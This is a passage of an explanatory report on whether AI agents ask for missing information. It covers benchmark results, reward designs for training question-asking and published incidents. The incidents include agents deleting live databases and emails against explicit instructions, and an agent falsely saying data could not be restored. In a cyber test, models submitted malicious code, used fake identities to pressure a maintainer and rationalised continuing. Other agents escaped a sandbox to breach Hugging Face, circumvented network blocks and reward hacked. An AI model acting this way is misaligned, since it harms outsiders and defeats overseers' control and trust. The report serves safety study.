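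An agent usually can't spot the blockers just by reading the request. It may have to open the database to see that seven similar columns could hold the "overall" rating the user mentioned. Trinh and colleagues tested this by letting Claude Opus 4.6 read the database requests and ask questions without exploring the database. It found 11% of the blockers, compared with 63% when it could explore.

The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions. A language model compares each question with the list of blockers and returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them. If the question targets none of them or is too broad, the model replies "irrelevant question". Each question can resolve only one blocker.

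The benchmark scores questions with Ask-F1, which works like the F1 score that Tao and colleagues used for search agents. It combines precision, the share of questions that target a blocker, with recall, the share of blockers the agent asks about. Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each uncover a different blocker. The agent has found 80% of the blockers, but only 8% of its questions were relevant:

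Ask-F1 = 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / (0.08 + 0.80) ≈ 14.5%

An ordinary average would be 44%, far too high for an agent that wastes 46 questions. An agent that found the same four blockers with five questions would score 80%.

### The April results

Trinh and colleagues also counted how many tasks each model solved in at least one of three runs. The "asking" columns below give the results when the model lacked the details and had to decide whether to ask.

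| Model | Database, full information | Database, asking | Software, full information | Software, asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 69% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 88% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 86% | 17% | 64% | 2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 87% | 5% | 72% | 3% |

Across both kinds of task, the models solved 75% to 89% of tasks when they had full information and 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask. Trinh and colleagues base their argument about judgment on this gap.

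The gap is partly built into the benchmark, because Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model solved it close to 90% of the time with every answer supplied. The benchmark can show how much of the gap an agent closes by asking, but not what share of failures in ordinary work comes from not asking, because every task is missing several pieces of information and guessing almost never works. The researchers also rejected blockers that an experienced developer could guess, such as a default of three retries, so an agent that sensibly fills in small details may do worse here than it would on the job. Limited skill also played some part, since Opus 4.6 failed 31% of the software tasks even with full information.

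An agent also has to resolve every blocker to pass a task, so missing some of them lowers its score a lot. If an agent finds each of four blockers 62% of the time, independently, it finds all four in about 15% of runs and has about a 38% chance of doing so at least once in three runs. Opus 4.6 found 62% of the blockers in the database tasks and solved 38% of the tasks, so an agent can ask about most of what it needs and still fail most tasks. The exact match with the calculation is a coincidence. The same calculation predicts under 1% for GPT-5.4 Pro, which found 23% of the blockers but solved 17% of the tasks, probably because it asked about everything in some tasks and almost nothing in others.

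### How the models failed

Trinh and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 sort more than 3,600 failed runs by type of error. The clearest differences between models appeared in the database tasks:

| Model | Blockers found | Relevant questions | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 62% | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 47% | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 23% | 38% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 15% | 25% | 1.0 |

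The GPT models tended to form a wrong belief early and build on it. When a request asked for mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 searched for badges of any kind. In another task, GPT-5.4 used a column called "economic_resilience" to represent "stable economic conditions", even though, according to the documentation, the column did not exist in the live database. Being able to ask made little difference to these models because they rarely noticed that information was missing. They also asked fewer than two questions per task, too few to resolve four blockers.

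Claude Opus 4.6 explored much more than other models, using up to five times as much text, but it often never ran the query that would have answered the question. It sometimes wrote that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. Trinh and colleagues report this in 45% (nine of 20) of its "alignment" failures, in which an agent pursues the wrong goal or submits work it has reason to think is wrong. In those runs, the agent had nobody to ask. The share was still 40% (eight of 20) when it could ask, which is better evidence on whether it knows when to ask.

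Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions, but many were too broad to get an answer. When it couldn't ask questions, most of its tool-use failures came from never taking the critical step, whereas when it could ask, it usually took that step but got it wrong.

According to Trinh and colleagues, one model needs to learn to detect uncertainty, Claude to act on it, and a third model to ask more precise questions. Only Claude's failure is clearly one of judgment, because the other two models may lack the skill to notice a gap or phrase a useful question.

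The patterns are also less stable than the researchers suggest. On software tasks, the models' errors looked more alike, and no model wrote that its task was impossible. The labels are hard to check. When Sonnet 4 relabeled runs, its new labels closely matched its first ones (a kappa of 0.93), but the researchers report only spot checks against human judgment.

### The same models in commercial harnesses

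Those runs used SWE-agent, a research harness, with a prompt that told the agent that a knowledgeable person was available and explained when to ask. People who use coding agents at work mostly use other harnesses and prompts. In May 2026, Trinh, Luu and colleagues tried HiL-Bench tasks in several of these other harnesses (*HiL-Dynamics*).

With default settings, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex solved 7% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code solved 3%. In SWE-agent, the same models had solved 29% and 27% of the full benchmark. The rates were lower in Codex and Claude Code partly because some commercial harnesses discourage or prevent questions once an agent moves from planning to writing code.

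The researchers then rewrote the instructions and gave the agents an additional tool for asking questions. Codex rose to 53% and Claude Code to 15%. Codex responded best when told that it must ask or it would fail, which raised its average from 0.5 questions to 4.7. The same instruction got Claude Code to only 12%. Claude Code had been inferring answers from patterns in the existing code, and it improved when the researchers forbade this.

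GPT-5.5 was therefore already able to ask useful questions in Codex, but the setup suppressed them. The stronger instruction to ask is nearly always right on HiL-Bench because every task has gaps that only a person can fill. In ordinary work, it would probably produce many unnecessary questions, so it isn't a good default.

### The leaderboard in December

Scores rose quickly over the rest of the year. These are some of the results that Trinh and colleagues listed on December 5, 2026, with margins of error of about 4 to 6 points:

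| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.67% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.33% |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.00% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.32% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.00% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.00% |
| GLM 5.3 | 58.33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 50.33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.67% |

The older scores have changed too. Opus 4.6 now stands at 38.33%, but text on the same page still calls it the best model at 24%. The page doesn't explain the difference. Comparing the December list with the scores in the paper gives a clue:

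| Model | Blockers found, paper | Tasks solved, paper | Tasks solved, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53% | 29% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 24% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 20% | 35% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29% | 15% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 9% | 10% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 12% | 7% | 6% |

Models that had found about half of the blockers gained 11 to 15 points, while those that had found fewer than 30% gained at most 4. This may be because Scale changed how the simulated colleague answers or gave agents more opportunity to use the answers. Either change would mainly help models that ask questions. Scale may also have repaired some tasks. Whatever the cause, comparing an April score with a December one could exaggerate progress by about 15 points.

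The paper's own figures are good evidence of progress, without any need to mix the two sets of scores. GPT-5.4 found 25% of the blockers and solved 9% of the tasks, while GPT-5.5 found 53% of the blockers and solved 29% of the tasks. For both models, 53% of the questions they asked were relevant. A new version doesn't always improve, though. Claude Opus 4.7 found barely more blockers than Opus 4.6, and a smaller share of its questions were relevant.

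In the December list, Muse Wonder solves about twice as many tasks as Opus 4.6, but it isn't necessarily twice as good at asking. Under the earlier assumptions, with four blockers per task and three runs, raising the chance of finding each blocker from 62% to 80% would raise the share of tasks solved from 38% to 79%.

### Asking and general ability

Being good at coding doesn't seem to make a model equally good at knowing when to ask. Scale Labs lists Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, where instructions are clear, but the model solves only 57% of HiL-Bench tasks. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different harnesses and half of HiL-Bench consists of database tasks. The HiL-Bench leaderboard also doesn't show how the new models do with full information, so some of their failures may come from limited skill. Even so, a gap of 42 points is hard to attribute to coding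 ability.

Newer models sometimes score lower than older ones from the same developer. Gemini 4 Carbon scored almost 12 points below its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, a larger difference than chance would normally produce. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7 points below GPT-5.5, though that difference could be due to chance.

A model can also be good at asking about missing facts but overstep its authority instead of asking for permission. GLM 5.3 scores 26 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on HiL-Bench, where a model can do well by asking about missing facts. In AuthorizationBench, however, GLM 5.3 had the highest rate of overstepping in any setup, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest.

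The fast rise suggests that developers can train models to ask. Meta seems to have worked on this deliberately. In September it released Muse Spark 1.3, which scores 66.89%. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) describes the model as easier to use in real-world settings. The news site Verdict reports that, according to Meta, the model asks about unclear prompts, seeks help when it runs into problems and asks for confirmation before significant changes.

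However, the scores reflect more than judgment. Two hundred of the 300 tasks are public, so developers can train on similar ones. The ranking also appears to use only the share of tasks solved, so a model could rank higher by asking many more questions, even if most were irrelevant. Claude Fable 5.2 and Muse Wonder are effectively tied at the top, so their order means little.

### Training a model to ask

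An experiment by Trinh and colleagues gives more direct evidence that training helps. They used reinforcement learning on Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model received 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a run, it also received points equal to the share of blockers it had found.

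For the agent that asked 50 questions and found four of five blockers, the reward would be

4 × 0.3 − 46 × 0.1 + 0.8 = −2.6

This is worse than the 0 points it would get for never asking. Finding the same four blockers with five questions would earn 1.9 points. In a task with five blockers, a successful question earns 0.5 points in total and a wasted one loses 0.1, so asking raises the expected score whenever the chance of success is above one in six. Unlike the rule for when to ask, this reward doesn't depend on how much harm a wrong guess would do, so it doesn't train a model to be more careful with the billing archive than with the order of a list.

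Trinh and colleagues trained the model on 120 tasks of one kind and tested it on 30 new tasks of each kind. Ask-F1 rose by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. The model also solved more tasks, although training didn't reward it for solving them. This is fairly strong evidence that better questions caused some of the improvement. Training on either kind of task also improved the model's questions on the other kind, but by less.

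The researchers conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve alone. That's possible, because its questions became more precise as well as more complete. But both kinds of task used the same tool, and every task had three to five blockers, so the model may partly have learned that these tests always contain gaps. Testing it on tasks with nothing missing would show whether it had also learned when not to ask. The sizes of the gains are also uncertain, because there were only 30 test tasks of each kind.

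Other researchers have included the decision not to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone made models ask about every query or ask questions too vague to help. They trained models with two rewards. One depends on whether the query really was ambiguous, so it teaches the model when to ask. The other measures how much the user's reply helped:

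reward = log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it)

A separate model, which doesn't change during training, estimates both probabilities. If the reply raises the model's estimate for the correct answer from 10% to 60%, the reward is log 6, or about 1.8. If the reply changes nothing, the reward is zero. A vague question therefore earns little, even if it is on the right topic.

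*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses a similar idea for agents that work with tools. It scores a question by how much the exchange raises the probability the model assigns to what the user wants. Both methods reward information, so they can score a question highly even if its answer hardly affects the result.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) rewards usefulness more directly. The method splits a complete task description into separate details, hides some of them and rewrites the rest as a natural-sounding request. The model earns a reward based on how much of the lost value its questions recover. This requires no recordings of real conversations, so developers can produce a lot of training material cheaply. CLARITI, the small question-asking model from *Asking What Matters*, also learned from gaps that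 researchers had created. All of these methods depend on already knowing what the user wanted.

### Questions that change the decision

Two tests from late 2026 suggest that high scores on questions about planted gaps may not carry over to other situations. *DelegationBench* (2026) uses 156 invented scenarios in which an agent must decide whether to act or ask. In one version, the model judges a proposed action; in another, it does the work itself with tools. Every model tested asked less often when acting than when judging, as in Su and Cardie's experiment with ambiguous questions. *DelegationBench* also found that a model could closely match human labels while ignoring changes to the scenario that should have changed its decision.

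*From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) tests whether agents ask about what matters. In each of the 43 tasks, the agent makes a plan, such as a schedule for drivers or nurses, for someone who knows facts missing from the agent's records. A program that calculates the best plan determines which of those facts would change it. For example, a driver's absence on Friday matters only if the best plan would otherwise have used that driver then.

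When information was missing, the first plans of four leading models were unworkable on 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32% to 41% of those that didn't, so they were only slightly better than chance at choosing what to ask about. This weakness is harder to detect with HiL-Bench, because all of its planted gaps matter and its simulated colleague dismisses questions about anything else.

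Zhou also ran 79 sessions with 19 people in place of the simulated user. When an agent proposed a wrong plan, the people's replies omitted the fact needed to correct it 43% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. An agent working with real people may therefore need to notice when a reply leaves out something it needs and ask again, whereas in HiL-Bench a well-aimed question almost always gets the exact answer.

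## What documented incidents show about cause

Experiments with planted gaps show what can make an agent misbehave, but not what did so in a particular case. Published incidents are closer to ordinary work. For each one, we can ask what people told the agent, what they left unsaid, what the agent could have known, and whether clearer wording would have prevented the act. The last answer is usually a guess, because nobody can repeat the original event. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and Anthropic both reran their incidents in simulation with different information, so those cases are much better evidence of cause.

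### From unstated limits to broken ones

In 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when a problem with its credentials blocked it. It found an access key in an unrelated file and, though nobody had asked it to delete anything, used the key to delete a storage volume that turned out to hold live data.

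Ji and colleagues call underspecification a core cause of this incident, and a rule about the key might well have saved the database. But to write that rule, Crane would have had to foresee that the agent would look for a key. Poor judgment explains the incident at least as well, because the agent could have checked what the volume held or stopped to ask. A key that worked only for its original purpose would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent decided.

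Permission was also the issue in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent spent money from a test cryptocurrency wallet. A sentence about what the money was for might have prevented this, but an agent that isn't sure whether it may spend money can ask first.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program, and had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes without permission. The agent deleted the database anyway, then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. His instructions were explicit, so clearer wording could hardly have helped. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, which protects the data even if an agent ignores its instructions.

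In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, clearly told an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before acting. It began deleting emails without approval and kept going when she told it to stop. According to Yue, her inbox was so large that the harness condensed the agent's history and dropped the rule. If so, the agent no longer had the rule when it acted, and a better-worded one could have been lost in the same way. A harness that required approval for each deletion would have enforced the rule.

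### The UK AI Security Institute's test

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge from July 2026 in which agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. The institute left internet access on and had the developers' safety filters switched off, to measure the most the models could do. In ten of the 122 runs, which covered seven models, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations.

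Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19. It overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in one of its 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

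The agent's notes on its task named three target networks and listed a few systems it must leave alone, but didn't mention outsiders. The institute had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for downloading tools, because these instructions had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope.

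Both omissions support the view that unclear instructions were to blame. But UK AISI adds that in some runs, agents behaved this way even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. Mythos 5 also had good evidence about where it was. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a trace in which the agent concluded that GitHub was "genuinely real". The agent still treated the developers it found there as part of the exercise.

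### Replaying the attack

The institute then tested whether better information would have stopped the agent. It published a summary on October 23 in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and a longer report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, gives the details. The researchers edited the harness's summary of the run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, then let the model continue from there for up to 50 turns. Another model simulated the internet, so nothing the agent did reached real people.

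The original summary called the maintainers "personas", which wrongly suggested that they were fictional. The researchers tested nine versions, all of which replaced such words, with 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 16 clarifications added. Some clarifications gave facts, such as that the agent was on the live public internet and that the attack would affect real people. One stated that the maintainers were not among the exercise's authorized targets. The researchers ran each model 25 times on each version, for 225 runs per model.

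The clarifications didn't lower Mythos 5's attack rate. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. The model wasn't simply failing to understand them, because its answers to direct questions changed. With about four clarifications, it said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked when it went back to work.

In a final version, the researchers kept the 16 clarifications and added a section telling the agent not to attack the maintainers and to undo what it had already done to them. Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%, but is clearly far below the rate without the ban.

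This result partly supports the view that unclear instructions were the cause, since an explicit ban prevented most of the attacks. But the missing facts about the target can't have been the cause at this stage, because supplying them changed nothing. The successful ban also named the particular people to leave alone, which the institute couldn't have done in advance because the agent had found those people by itself.

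Parts of the experiment's design may have made the model harder to stop, and others easier. The edited summary still listed the agent's next steps against the maintainers, so it contained a plan to attack alongside the reasons not to. Scope instructions also normally come from the user or the system prompt, where the model might take them more seriously. But the ban came at the end of the summary, which may have made it more effective than the same words at the start of the task. Every run began in the middle of an attack, so the experiment tested whether the model would stop and can't show whether clearer instructions would have prevented the attack.

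### Reasons that favored carrying on

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached conclusions that let it continue instead of weighing the evidence fairly. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. It also argued that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because no legitimate exercise would target a real stranger, which assumes that the attack was part of the exercise.

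All the invalid arguments favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also became more likely to say the maintainer was simulated as its attack went on, even with all 16 clarifications. The researchers had another model review what the agent learned during those 25 runs. In 18 runs, the reviewing model judged that the new evidence counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise. It judged the evidence neutral in six runs and supportive of a link in one.

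A lack of ability doesn't explain this well, because Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models. An ordinary failure to ask doesn't explain it either, because the agent raised the question of whether its target was real, then answered it in the way that suited its task. However, much of this evidence comes from models' written reasoning and their answers to questions, which may not reflect what caused their behavior.

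Other models showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it may have recognized the situation as a test of its alignment. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

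The researchers wrote 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether the incident was a fluke. In each, the agent had a cybersecurity challenge with a specified target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
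| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

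GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same rate for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack was out of scope or harmful, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would be difficult in practice. Limited skill can therefore hide a willingness to overstep, and a more capable model with the same willingness might do more harm.

The low rates of the newer Claude models are harder to interpret. These models suspected they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, and they may behave well partly for that reason. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate may be higher than it would be on a real network. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low because it ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs.

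### Anthropic's account of its own incidents

In an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic describes four similar incidents from its own testing, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts incorrectly stated that the models had no internet access, when a misconfiguration had left it open. None of the prompts specified which systems the models were authorized to attack.

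Three of the cases began with a blocked or failing task. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking its intended target without success, then found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one and attacked that. An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically, and began attacking neighboring systems. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command didn't work, and it tried seven more times before the run ended.

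In the fourth case, which Anthropic considers the most serious, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. It had settled on this plan early in the run, after reading a document in the exercise that suggested it. Fifteen outside systems, probably all security companies' scanners, installed the package, and the model used one company's leaked credentials to enter that company's database.

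Opus 4.7 provides the clearest test of what kind of information was missing. Its reasoning showed that it knew the company was real, but it assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Anthropic replayed moments from the run with different additions:

| Addition | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
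| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence about permission made a large difference, but more evidence that the company was real made none. A clearer statement of authority would probably have prevented this attack, but the model could also have noticed the problem itself. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorized, the model answered yes 75% of the time. When then asked who had authorized it, and whether that covered a real company's live system, it acknowledged every time that it had no permission. In the replays, it raised the question of authorization unprompted only 1.5% of the time. That is a judgment failure by the definition used here, though the instructions contributed to it.

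Mythos 5 was harder to stop. When it was about to commit to its plan, signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its limits about as often. An unambiguous statement that the site was on the public internet made it abandon the original plan in every replay, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated site to use instead.

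The institute's 16 clarifications were also fairly unambiguous, yet they failed to stop the same model. One possible reason is position, since Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool result, while the institute's clarifications were scattered through a long summary. Anthropic found that position mattered a lot for another kind of message, a user's reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope:

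| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The original run lasted almost 1,900 actions. If a reminder loses half its effect within a few turns, a sentence in the original prompt might have little effect by the time the agent is likely to violate it. But such a sentence might have kept the agent from forming the plan at all, which these replays can't test. The replays suggest that a harness could help by repeating the limits just before risky actions.

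The research model's instructions had given it a goal but no acceptable way to fail, so Anthropic also tried adding that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in its environment made the task impossible. In every replay with this change, the model quit within four turns when its target went down.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures and that Claude apparently attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also acknowledged that it should not have relied only on what Claude said to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

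In one experiment behind this change, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results that its tools had returned during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such signs in about 1% of its actions. The comparison isn't quite even, because the fresh copies had to answer the question and the original agent could ignore it. But the original agent usually did take a position, describing the results as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions.

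Anthropic identified one decision as a mistake, though it didn't find a single cause in training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where it earned a reward only by accepting failure. The second version's training left out those tasks and added a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

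In a later experiment, Anthropic gave a half-trained copy of the model more of this kind of alignment training. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, that copy averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. This is fairly good evidence that training affected the behavior, but the test used only 12 scenarios and doesn't show whether the penalty for asking questions mattered. Still, the choice between the two versions shows that preferring agents that don't interrupt can lead to choosing a model that oversteps.

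### OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident

Also in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The agents were supposed to solve cybersecurity exercises, and some inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

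The trouble began earlier, in May, when an agent without internet access had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on online files. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to get around the restriction instead of reporting that it couldn't continue. Over the following weeks, agents used a shared software service to leave each other notes, including requests for missing files and advice on getting online.

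OpenAI names four patterns of misalignment behind the incident. As quoted in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, they include reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend) and "persistence on seemingly impossible tasks". The designers suspected that a few of the exercises had no solution. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the models concluded the same, and that this appears to have led them to cheat.

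Better task design would have removed some of that pressure. If someone had told the May agent to report missing files, it might have done so. But unclear wording is a weak explanation for the July break-in. One agent tried to reach the internet, was blocked, and found a way around the block. Like the lock in the backup example, the block was a strong hint that the agent wasn't allowed to do this.

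An impossible task probably isn't enough to cause such an attack either. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the incident in which the agent couldn't complete its task honestly. None of the eight regular Claude models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic also tested a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to be more willing to reward hack, and that version attacked in 38% of runs. OpenAI's models may respond differently, but the results suggest that a model's training matters at least as much as whether it can complete its task honestly.

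One criticism of OpenAI's account is that it left out a written requirement that covered the conduct. OpenAI's Model Spec, for instance, had already called for agents to stay within an agreed scope of autonomy. If the agents broke an existing rule, it is more useful to ask why their training didn't make them follow it. But unlike an instruction in the prompt, a company document affects an agent only through training or through what the harness shows it.

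People also had chances to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. On June 27, staff traced suspicious network activity to one of the exercises, but on-call responders advised that they didn't need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI took the compromised copy of the shared service offline, closed the weaknesses it had found and restricted the requests that agents could make. It restarted the exercises on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

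### Which incidents become public

Published incidents can't show how often unclear instructions lead to harm, because people publish incidents that are striking. A deleted database makes news, but an agent that asks which database to delete, or guesses correctly, doesn't. Published cases may also overrepresent broken explicit rules, since a user who gave a clear order has a better story and less to be embarrassed about than one who gave a vague order.

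For the testing incidents, at least, there is some idea of how many runs went well. Agents overstepped in 8% of the institute's 122 runs. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no case of similar severity beyond its four incidents, which together involved seven runs. That suggests such severe behavior was rare in its records, although an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four. The institute's figure comes from tests that asked models to attack something with safeguards off, so it doesn't apply to an agent that tidies files or answers email. Anthropic's search covered many transcripts unrelated to cybersecurity, but all four incidents came from cybersecurity exercises with safeguards off.

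People who explain an incident usually have a stake in the explanation. A user who has lost data has reason to blame the agent, and the company that sells the agent has reason to blame the user's settings. A laboratory may prefer a cause it has already fixed, so Anthropic's finding that its newer models behave better is convenient for the company. Its revised account is more credible because Anthropic now blames the model and a training decision, whereas in July it mostly blamed a misconfiguration. The institute likewise admitted that its own prompts and open internet access contributed.

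Outside review can help with this problem. METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research examined the agents' behavior in the Hugging Face incident, and METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four cases with access to transcripts and staff. Nobody has done a similar review of the PocketOS or Yue inbox incidents, and the public explanation of each comes mainly from the person who suffered the loss.
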